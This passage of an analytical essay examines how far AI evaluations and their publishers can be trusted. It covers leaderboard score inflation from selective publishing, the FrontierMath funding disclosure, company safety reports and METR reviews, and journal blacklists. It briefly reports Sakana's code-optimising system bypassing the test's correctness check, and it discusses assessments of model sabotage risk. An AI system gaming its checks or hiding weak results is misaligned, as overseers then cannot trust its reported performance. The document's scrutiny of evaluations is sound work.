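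Publishing only the best score inflates a ranking even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Visitors ask different questions and have different tastes, so the copies score 1188, 1195, 1201, 1206 and 1210. The average is 1200, but if only the 1210 appears on the leaderboard, the model looks ten points better than it is.

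The more identical copies of a model are entered, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 copies will on average score about 20 points too high. A rival that enters a model only once will lose to the best copy about four times in five, even if the rival's model is truly 10 points better.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the real leaderboard without telling Arena. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

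Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that Cohere's Command A ranked 19th, but this ranking doesn't affect the paper's arithmetic.

Arena replied that the two scores for the same model had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that could publish only the higher score would gain four places from noise alone.

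Arena's better objection was that the gain in the paper's simulation depended on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes. That implies a standard error of about 5 points per score, half the figure in the example above. More votes make each score less noisy, which reduces the gain from picking the highest one.

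The two sides also seemed to disagree about how much of the data went to open models, which anyone can download, but their figures were close. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that release only their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), for a total of 38.6%.

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena distinguished luck from real differences between versions. If one version really is better, helping the developer find it is part of a leaderboard's job. This is a fair defence if the developer then releases the version that won. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which confused users who didn't find it that good, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had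 entered a version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection.

Arena also said it published only the score of the model a developer released. This answer disappointed Willison, because a developer could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

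The leaderboard has since changed several of its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks a score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes come in. New votes help because they are independent of the luck that gave one copy the highest score. In the example with five copies, pooling 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones would cut the ten-point excess to about five, and counting only the new votes would remove it on average. By April 2026, Arena also required developers that wanted a score listed before release to confirm in writing that they would release the same model.

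These changes fix much of the problem, but they don't meet the researchers' main request, which was for Arena to publish every score. Under the September policy, Arena sends the scores of unreleased versions only to the developer. Arena also has more to lose from offending developers than it did as a university project. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

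### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the research group that showed how much scaffolds and hosting companies affect scores, also makes a respected benchmark, FrontierMath. Its problems are very hard, unpublished and written by professional mathematicians. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

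That same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

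None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that anything was wrong with the problems. But anyone who read about the 25% score in December would have assumed that OpenAI had no more access to the answers than its competitors did. A reader who trusted Epoch's name could not have discovered the arrangement from the score.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove cheating either, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. Publishing the lower score counts in Epoch's favour, because it was unflattering to a company that had paid Epoch.

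### Whether companies' safety reports support their conclusions

The big AI developers are better known than any evaluator. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks their safety practices, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities. He argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the companies often reported strong performance and then concluded that the model was safe without explaining why.

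OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the model was only close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and didn't say which results would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks. The earlier model had already broken into two of them, so these results were an odd basis for ruling out dangerous hacking skills.

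Stein-Perlman also thinks the companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, a model scored 0.51 when METR tested it but 0.21 when Anthropic did. Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain the difference. On some of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 100%. That model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't justified that conclusion.

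Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A change that large isn't surprising, because a model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries. Allowing several attempts can also reflect real use, since a user who can recognise a good answer will often try again.

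Stein-Perlman says that the examples of poor elicitation are cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples therefore show that serious underestimates happen, but not how often. The complaint about missing explanations has better support, because Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored reports from the same three companies and also found that no report stated which results would have changed its conclusion.

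Later reports partly answer the criticism, at least in Anthropic's case. The company began to publish arguments about risk as well as scores, and to let METR criticise those arguments. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the first of these reports that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR also reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear.

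An argument can be set out in writing and still be weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risk of AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't made public.

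Anthropic's next report came out in August. Its public version described the speedup from AI as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was accurate for 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a much lower number.

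In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anyone who trusted Anthropic's name in August would therefore have been right about the danger at the time, but possibly wrong about how close the models were to the threshold. These reviews cover only Anthropic, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Google now explain their conclusions better.

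### Errors found by students, a YouTuber and an anonymous account

In June 2023 a paper by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) claimed that GPT-4 could get a perfect score on questions from the university's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. Three MIT undergraduates, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, found that some of the published test questions were impossible to answer because they referred to missing diagrams or earlier parts of an exercise, so a perfect score was a sign that something was wrong with the test.

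The students then read the code and found that GPT-4 had graded its own answers against the correct ones. The program kept trying new prompts until an answer passed, and some prompts contained worked examples nearly identical to the question. The students published these findings within days, and the paper was withdrawn later that month.

An anonymous X user prompted an equally quick correction in February 2025. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company co-founded by one of the inventors of the design behind modern chatbots, had announced a system that rewrote computer code to run 10 to 100 times faster. The user, main_horse, ran an example that was supposed to be 150 times faster and found that it was three times slower. The system had bypassed the test's check for correct output. Sakana acknowledged the fault within days and promised to revise its paper.

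A correction to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge whose scores nearly every developer used to report, took longer. In August 2023, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained and an engineer, Josh Stapleton, showed that some of its questions had wrong answers in the key or lacked the text needed to answer them. The following year, a team led by researchers at the University of Edinburgh checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of all questions had errors. In the virology section, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. They published a corrected sample, but developers kept reporting scores on the original.

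These critics all gave readers something to check. Anyone could read the impossible exam questions or run Sakana's code, but the X account that made the claim about 94% of safety papers gave them nothing to look at.

The cases also make outsiders look more reliable than they are, because a false accusation by an unknown person rarely gets written up. For every outsider who was right, as main_horse was, there may be dozens who ran somebody's code incorrectly and announced that it didn't work.

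### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

The students could read the MIT team's questions, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They saw training records and unreleased models' benchmark scores, and held about 15 interviews with staff, but they didn't try the unreleased models.

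Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by their subjective estimate.

METR sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details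 were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse.

That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but a company with something to hide could also claim it. Readers can't tell from the redactions alone which is the case.

Readers can still learn something from the public evidence. METR fitted a trend to a score that combines many benchmarks, and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis, and under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's progress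 before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make its later speedup look larger.

The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration fairly well and a doubling less well. To accept the doubling, a reader has to trust METR's interpretation of records that it can't show.

There are some grounds for trusting METR's findings. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted key evidence, and admitted that its own team disagreed. McCandlish, who can see all the evidence, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

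METR's ties to Anthropic are harder to weigh here than they would be if METR had found a model safe. A finding of rapid acceleration is a warning to regulators, but it may also have appealed to investors ahead of Anthropic's share sale. That possible appeal makes McCandlish's agreement less reassuring too. But Mother Jones reported that the METR researcher who had been discussing a job with Anthropic turned it down.

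METR's reputation doesn't show that the 80% is right. Other people can examine the tasks behind METR's time-horizon estimates and repeat many of the tests. But working out why a company's research has sped up is a different skill, and METR has no record of earlier estimates, later confirmed or refuted, that would show how good it is at this. Even Anthropic's own staff, who had full access, had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

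The estimate also doesn't apply to other companies. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI published richer data on its own research later in November and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The difference may come from the companies themselves or from how the two analyses were done. Outsiders can't tell which, because METR's best evidence is hidden.

A second evaluator with the same access could at least report whether it interpreted the evidence the same way. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. For now, an official citing METR's work could fairly write that outside researchers with unusual access judged, from mostly secret evidence, that progress had roughly doubled. METR didn't claim that AI has doubled the speed of AI research.

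### Why a handful of cases can't give an error rate

People look much harder for errors in famous work, so the problems found in Arena, FrontierMath and MMLU don't show that well-known sources are no better than unknown ones. In an invented example, well-known sources publish 100 results, of which 10 are wrong, and unknown sources publish 1,000, of which 400 are wrong. If somebody carefully checks half of the well-known sources' results but only 1% of the others, they will find about five errors by well-known sources and four by unknown ones. Judged by that count, the well-known sources would seem slightly worse, although the unknown ones were wrong four times as often.

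To estimate the real rates, researchers would have to draw a random sample of results from both groups, hide the names and repeat the tests. They would also need to decide what counts as an error. Arena's votes were genuine and FrontierMath's problems were hard, so a study that looked only for false numbers might have found nothing wrong with either. No such study of AI evaluations appears to exist, and it would be expensive because many of the models are no longer available and some were never available.

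These few cases are enough to show that a good name doesn't guarantee a reliable result, and that people without one can be right. Most of the well-known sources here reported real measurements, and several corrected themselves when challenged. Their faults were mostly in what they left out, such as the other 26 scores, the funder or the reason for calling a model safe. This suggests that readers can usually trust a respected source not to invent its numbers, but still need to find out what it didn't report.

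## One person's list or an agreed standard

Readers who can't find out what a source left out have to rely on someone else's judgement. They can rely on one person, as people did with Beall's blacklist, or on experts who have agreed on criteria. The two approaches overlap, because Beall also published criteria, and someone still has to judge each report against the agreed ones. They differ mainly in who writes the rules and how far the person applying them may follow a hunch.

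Hunches can be valuable, because someone who has read hundreds of evaluations may notice a trick that no committee has written a criterion for. But most readers can't tell that person from a crank, and published criteria give them something to check.

### How many warnings are right

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 evaluations are unreliable. The compiler of a list flags 60% of the unreliable ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. That makes 120 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so 75% of the 160 flagged evaluations are unreliable. The other 80 unreliable evaluations are among the 840 without a flag. A reader who picks an unflagged evaluation has nearly a 10% chance of getting an unreliable one, down from 20% without the list.

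If only 50 of the 1,000 are unreliable, the same compiler, working just as carefully, flags 30 of them and about 48 sound ones, so only about 39% of the flags are right. A compiler who does well with careless newcomers may therefore do badly with established evaluators, who make fewer mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of experts, who also make both kinds of error.

Nobody appears to have measured these rates for AI evaluations, but researchers have for academic publishing. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* describes software that screened 15,191 journals and flagged 1,437. Its makers concluded that 345 flags were wrong and that the software had missed about 1,780 bad journals. About 76% of the flags were right, much as in the first example, but the software caught only 38% of the bad journals.

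Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, tested a simple rule for spotting papers that companies invent and sell to researchers. The rule caught 94% of known fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of presumably genuine papers. It flagged 16.3% of a sample from 2023, from which the team estimated that 5.8% of papers were fake. On those figures, only about a third of the flagged papers were fake. The estimate also depends heavily on the rate of wrongly flagged papers. If that rate were 14%, which a test on 400 papers can't rule out, the estimated share of fakes would fall to about 3%.

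### Flagging a source and everything it publishes

Suppose the 1,000 evaluations in the first example come from 100 sources, ten from each. Half the results from the 20 worst sources are unreliable, as are one in eight from the other 80. A compiler who correctly identifies all 20 of the worst sources would still flag 100 sound results along with 100 unreliable ones, and would miss another 100 unreliable results from the other sources.

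In return, the compiler needs 100 verdicts instead of 1,000, and readers are warned about a flagged source's next result before anyone has examined it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse the flagged sources are than the rest.

In academic publishing, the difference in quality between questionable journals and others is smaller than the word "predatory" suggests. Stephen (2024), in *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators*, cites a review of 353 articles from questionable nursing journals. The reviewers rated 48.4% as poor, 47.9% as average and 3.7% as excellent. About 5% of the articles contained information that could harm patients, so it was still useful to warn readers about these journals.

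Stephen also used software to look for statistical mistakes that changed whether a result counted as significant. Among psychology articles that the software could check, 12.7% of those in blacklisted journals had such a mistake, compared with 10.5% in journals indexed by Web of Science and 7.9% in a middle group. These differences could be due to chance. The software could check fewer than a third of the articles, and only for one kind of mistake. The blacklisted journals were clearly worse at reporting ethics review, which was mentioned in 26% of their articles on human participants, compared with 47% in the Web of Science journals.

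### How far journal lists agree

Strinzel, Severin and colleagues made the main comparison of such lists in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* (2019). They downloaded four lists in December 2018: Beall's, which an anonymous academic had taken over; the DOAJ; and a blacklist and an approved list from Cabells, an American company that sells subscriptions to both. They also sorted each list's criteria by how easily an outsider could check them.

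| List | Journals | Criteria that one source is enough to check | Criteria that need personal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's blacklist | 1,404, plus 1,205 publishers | 31% | 24% |
| Cabells' blacklist | 10,671 | 35% | 17% |
| DOAJ (approved) | 12,357 | 77% | 13% |
| Cabells' approved list | 11,057 | 47% | 31% |

Checking the remaining criteria requires several sources or contact with the journal. The DOAJ's criteria are the easiest to check because many only require a journal to disclose something. Of the criteria on peer review, 57% require personal judgement.

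Beall's and Cabells' blacklists had only 234 journals in common. That count understates their agreement, because Beall often listed a publisher instead of each of its journals, and 63% of the publishers on Cabells' blacklist were also on Beall's. The DOAJ and Cabells' approved list shared 980 journals, although the DOAJ takes only open-access journals and most of those on Cabells' list charge for subscriptions.

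Strinzel and colleagues found 72 journals that were on both a blacklist and a whitelist. Cabells then told them that its blacklist had contained internal errors, and that a corrected version had 347 fewer journals. *Correction for Strinzel et al.* (2022) reduced the 72 to 61, because 11 of the 37 journals on both Cabells' blacklist and the DOAJ should not have been on the blacklist. The team couldn't repeat the study with newer lists because Cabells' data had become ten times as expensive.

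About one in 200 of the DOAJ's journals was also on a blacklist. This small overlap doesn't show that the other entries are right, because a bad journal can be in the DOAJ and missing from the blacklist.

The choice of list can affect funding. In Belgium, the research-monitoring centre ECOOM screens journals for a publication database used to help decide university funding. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* reports that the number of questionable journals fell by 120 in the round when screeners replaced Beall's list with Cabells'. Other changes between the rounds may explain part of the drop.

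### Whether two people reach the same verdict

Agreed criteria are supposed to make verdicts depend less on who gives them. For *Format Aside*, three librarians separately applied 27 of Beall's criteria to 81 established journals in their own field. By majority verdict, 45 journals failed at least one criterion, but none failed a criterion about integrity. The most common failure was having no policy for preserving articles.

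All three librarians gave the same answer 87.5% of the time. But established journals pass most criteria, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. In *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in otolaryngology*, two people who checked trial reports against the CONSORT checklist agreed 87% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32.

Training helps raters agree. Four people applied STARD, a reporting checklist for studies of medical tests, to papers on glaucoma. *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma* reports agreement (kappa) of 0.93 between the senior rater and a junior doctor trained for such work, but 0.55 between the senior rater and a pharmacology researcher new to this kind of study.

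People agree much less when they have to judge whether a result is sound. Cochrane's RoB 2 is a detailed procedure for judging how likely a medical trial is to be biased. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four people applied it to 70 trials. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.45 on whether patients had been properly assigned to treatments at random, and 0.16 on the overall verdict. Caban's raters showed the same pattern. Experts who agree on a standard for AI evaluations can therefore expect raters to be fairly consistent on whether a report gives the number of trials, but much less consistent on whether the testers tried hard enough.

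Raters can also agree perfectly on a criterion that picks out the wrong thing. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) compared journals that indexes had removed with journals picked at random. Citations and the number of articles seemed to identify the removed journals well, scoring about 0.77 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a journal has to be fairly prominent to get into an index, and the measures had been detecting that prominence. When the comparison journals were of similar size and still indexed, the scores fell to between 0.46 and 0.48.

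Self-citation is another doubtful warning sign. According to Physics World, authors in questionable journals cite themselves unusually often. But Stephen found slightly less self-citation in blacklisted psychology journals than in the others, and *A Graph Approach* found that removed journals cited themselves less often. A panel could easily have voted for self-citation as a warning sign because it sounds plausible.

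### The time a verdict takes

One person can publish a warning on the day a bad result appears. Beall began collecting suspicious emails in 2008, but the experts who met in Ottawa didn't agree on a definition of a predatory journal until 2019. Approved lists can also be slow to correct themselves. The DOAJ tightened its rules in 2014, after Bohannon's fake paper, and took from January 2015 to December 2017 to make its existing journals reapply (Dony, Raskinet and colleagues, 2020, *How Reliable and Useful Is Cabell's Blacklist?*).

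An unreliable AI evaluation can spread before a panel could meet. Several Blockchain.News articles repeated the 94% claim within about a minute of one another, though nobody seems to have measured how fast such evaluations spread in general.

Most of the delay comes from writing criteria, however, and experts need to do that only once. Minozzi's raters took an average of 28 minutes per trial to apply RoB 2. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, STREAM appeared in August, and Reed and colleagues published their scores in October. If STREAM had existed in April, someone could have scored the o3 report within days. A standard will still lag behind new kinds of cheating, which an experienced critic may spot first.

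Speed also helps false accusations spread. A journal that Cabells listed by mistake could lose authors long before the company found the error.

### Reasons, notice, appeal and the risk of a lawsuit

Under an agreed standard, a source can respond to a specific criticism, and Reed and colleagues let the companies object before publication. Someone compiling a list can also let sources respond, but doesn't have to. Dony and colleagues report that Cabells' appeals policy is hard to find and available only to subscribers, so a publisher might have to pay Cabells to learn how to challenge its entry.

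A fair procedure would give the source the reasons and evidence, a few weeks to reply, an appeal to someone other than the compiler, and removal from the list once it has fixed the fault. But readers go on trusting a bad result while the compiler waits for a reply. A compiler could publish at once when the evidence is public, as with a missing sample size, and give notice first when the criticism depends on private information or suggests dishonesty.

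Precise and public criteria can still be unfair. Sabel's rule gives a paper one point if the corresponding author uses a private email address, one for a hospital affiliation and one for coming from any of seven countries, including China and India. It flags any paper with at least three points. A hospital doctor in India who uses a private email address could be flagged for a paper that would pass if the same doctor worked in Germany. Counting the country may make the rule more accurate on average, but it penalizes the doctor for other people's fraud, and the doctor can do nothing about it.

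Defamation law gives compilers another reason to state their evidence. In England and Wales, a company that sues must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The compiler can argue that the entry is true or that it is an honest opinion, but the honest opinion defence works only if the entry indicates what the opinion is based on. A bare name under the heading "predatory" is therefore risky. An entry such as "This report claims there were no failures but doesn't give the number of trials" is much safer, because anyone can check it.

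Someone who compiles a list may be unable to afford a lawsuit, even one they would win. Strinzel and colleagues think Beall's list probably closed because of lawsuits, though Beall blamed pressure from his university. His anonymous successor is harder to sue, but a listed publisher can't find out whether that person has a conflict of interest. A panel that only writes criteria doesn't accuse anyone, so the legal risk passes to whoever applies them.

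### Who gets a seat

Companies can't join a one-person list and outvote its author, which may be its greatest strength in a field where so many experts work for developers or depend on them for access. But companies can still put pressure on the author's employer, as publishers did with Beall. A one-person list also has nobody who can overrule the author's prejudices.

A panel can correct one member's bias only if the others don't share it. The group that defined predatory journals drew heavily on people in Canada, and most of the people who wrote STREAM came from three organisations. In a field this small, the recognised experts are often the people whose work the criteria will judge. They could shut others out without acting in bad faith. For example, if they required evaluators to test a model without its safeguards, anyone the developer refused to help would fail automatically, including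 the developer's harshest critics.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn of both industry and ideological capture. They think plans for independent evaluation focus too much on leading developers and catastrophic risks, and neglect everyday uses such as screening job applicants. They want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks call for regulation. Their own organisations work on AI evaluation and could gain from a wider remit, but their concern applies to any panel. People who expect catastrophe would write different standards from people who worry about hiring software, so whichever group invites the panel's members has an advantage.

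Panels could reserve seats for newcomers and for known critics such as Bak-Coleman, and publish dissenting members' reasons next to each criterion. Critics might refuse, since joining could make a standard they dislike look more widely supported. Those who refuse can still apply the published criteria and show where the criteria fail, as Bak-Coleman did with AEF-1.

Commercial lists have a different bias, toward length, because a longer list looks more comprehensive to customers. Cabells' blacklist passed 20,000 journals in January 2026, and Research Information's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports database passes 20,000-journal milestone* (2026) presents that total as an achievement. When Dony and colleagues checked 4,681 of the blacklist's entries in 2019, they found that 3,229 of the journals had never published an article. Empty journals mislead hardly anyone, but including them makes the list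 longer.

### Gaming the criteria

Criteria that outsiders can easily check are often just as easy for a dishonest source to meet. A journal can add a policy page in minutes, so the DOAJ's 77% also has a drawback. Similarly, sellers of fake papers who read Sabel's study can tell their customers to stop using private email addresses.

AI has made predatory journals harder to identify. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* notes that poor language and crude websites used to expose them, but that generative AI now produces polished sites and convincing policies. Bad grammar is one of Cabells' criteria, and it may soon mainly penalize honest editors who write in a second language.

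A single compiler can keep some methods secret, and an experienced one may sense that something is wrong with a report that passes every formal check. But secrecy prevents honest sources from correcting mistakes. Cabells publishes its criteria but not how many points each one carries, so a journal's editors can't work out why it crossed the threshold.

A better defence is to choose criteria that are hard to fake. Suppose an evaluator has to publish all 2,000 of a model's answers with their grades, and an outsider regrades 50 chosen at random. If 10% of the grades were wrong, the chance of all 50 being correct would be 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Grading properly would usually be easier than cheating. For weaker signs, *Beyond predatory journals* recommends treating them as a reason to look more closely, because honest journals can show the same signs.

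### Mixed designs

A compiler could cite a public criterion and the evidence for every entry. This would meet the objection that sources can't answer a secret charge, lower the legal risk, and let readers ignore any criterion they consider unfair. Cabells comes close, since each entry names the journal's violations and normally the date of the last review, but Dony and colleagues' audit found two journals listed twice with different charges. One journal's first entry gave three violations and its second gave four, with only one in common. The reviews were eight months apart, so the journal may have changed, but different reviewers may also have judged it differently.

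About half of the entries listed exactly seven violations, although Cabells had more than 60 criteria. Dony and colleagues suspect that reviewers may have stopped looking once a journal had enough points. A compiler could avoid this by checking every criterion and recording passes as well as failures. But including evidence in each entry does not prevent capture, because the compiler still decides whom to investigate.

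Rating individual results would keep a source's bad work from counting against its good work. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators' findings to apply only to the version and use tested, never to a developer or brand in general. The same rule would suit ratings of the evaluators. STREAM already works this way. Reed and colleagues scored each test separately and published their reasons.

The drawback is labour, since rating 1,000 evaluations at 28 minutes each would take one person about 12 weeks of full-time work, and a second rater would double that. Software could do a first pass. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, a program wrongly flagged 39 of 3,375 ordinary papers and missed 433 of 3,370 suspected fakes. If 5.8% of papers are fake, about 82% of its flags would be right, which is far better than Sabel's rule. But that program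 was trained on many known fakes, and nobody has a comparable collection of unreliable AI evaluations. With individual ratings, readers also get no warning about a result that came out this morning.

Several competing lists would reduce the power of any one compiler. Suppose three people compile lists independently, each with the error rates in the first example, and a reader acts only on warnings that appear on at least two lists. About 130 of the 200 unreliable evaluations would get two or more warnings, but only about six of the 800 sound ones would. About 96% of the shared warnings would be right, compared with 75% for a single list.

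If two of the three copied the third, the figure would fall back to 75%. Journal lists seem to borrow from one another. infoDOCKET's *Qualitative content analysis of watchlists vs safelists* (2020) summarises an analysis of four blacklists and ten approved lists, which found that Beall still influenced the blacklists. Strinzel and colleagues suspect that Cabells used Beall's list to find publishers. Competing lists of AI evaluators would have the same weakness if their compilers read the same few forums.

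Florath (2026), in *Aletheia-Probe*, describes a free program that looks up a journal on several lists and shows what each one contains and where they conflict. For journals on none of the lists, it uses signs such as fewer than 0.5 citations per paper, which may mostly identify obscurity, as *A Graph Approach* found. When there is too little evidence, it returns "UNKNOWN". Florath warns that honest regional journals in languages other than English will get this result more often, and that it usually reflects a gap in the lists.

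A similar program for AI evaluators would return "UNKNOWN" for most newcomers. That would be fairer than a guess, as long as readers didn't take it as a mild accusation, as they did with Beall's "Watchlist". Florath hasn't yet published a test of how often the original program's verdicts are right.
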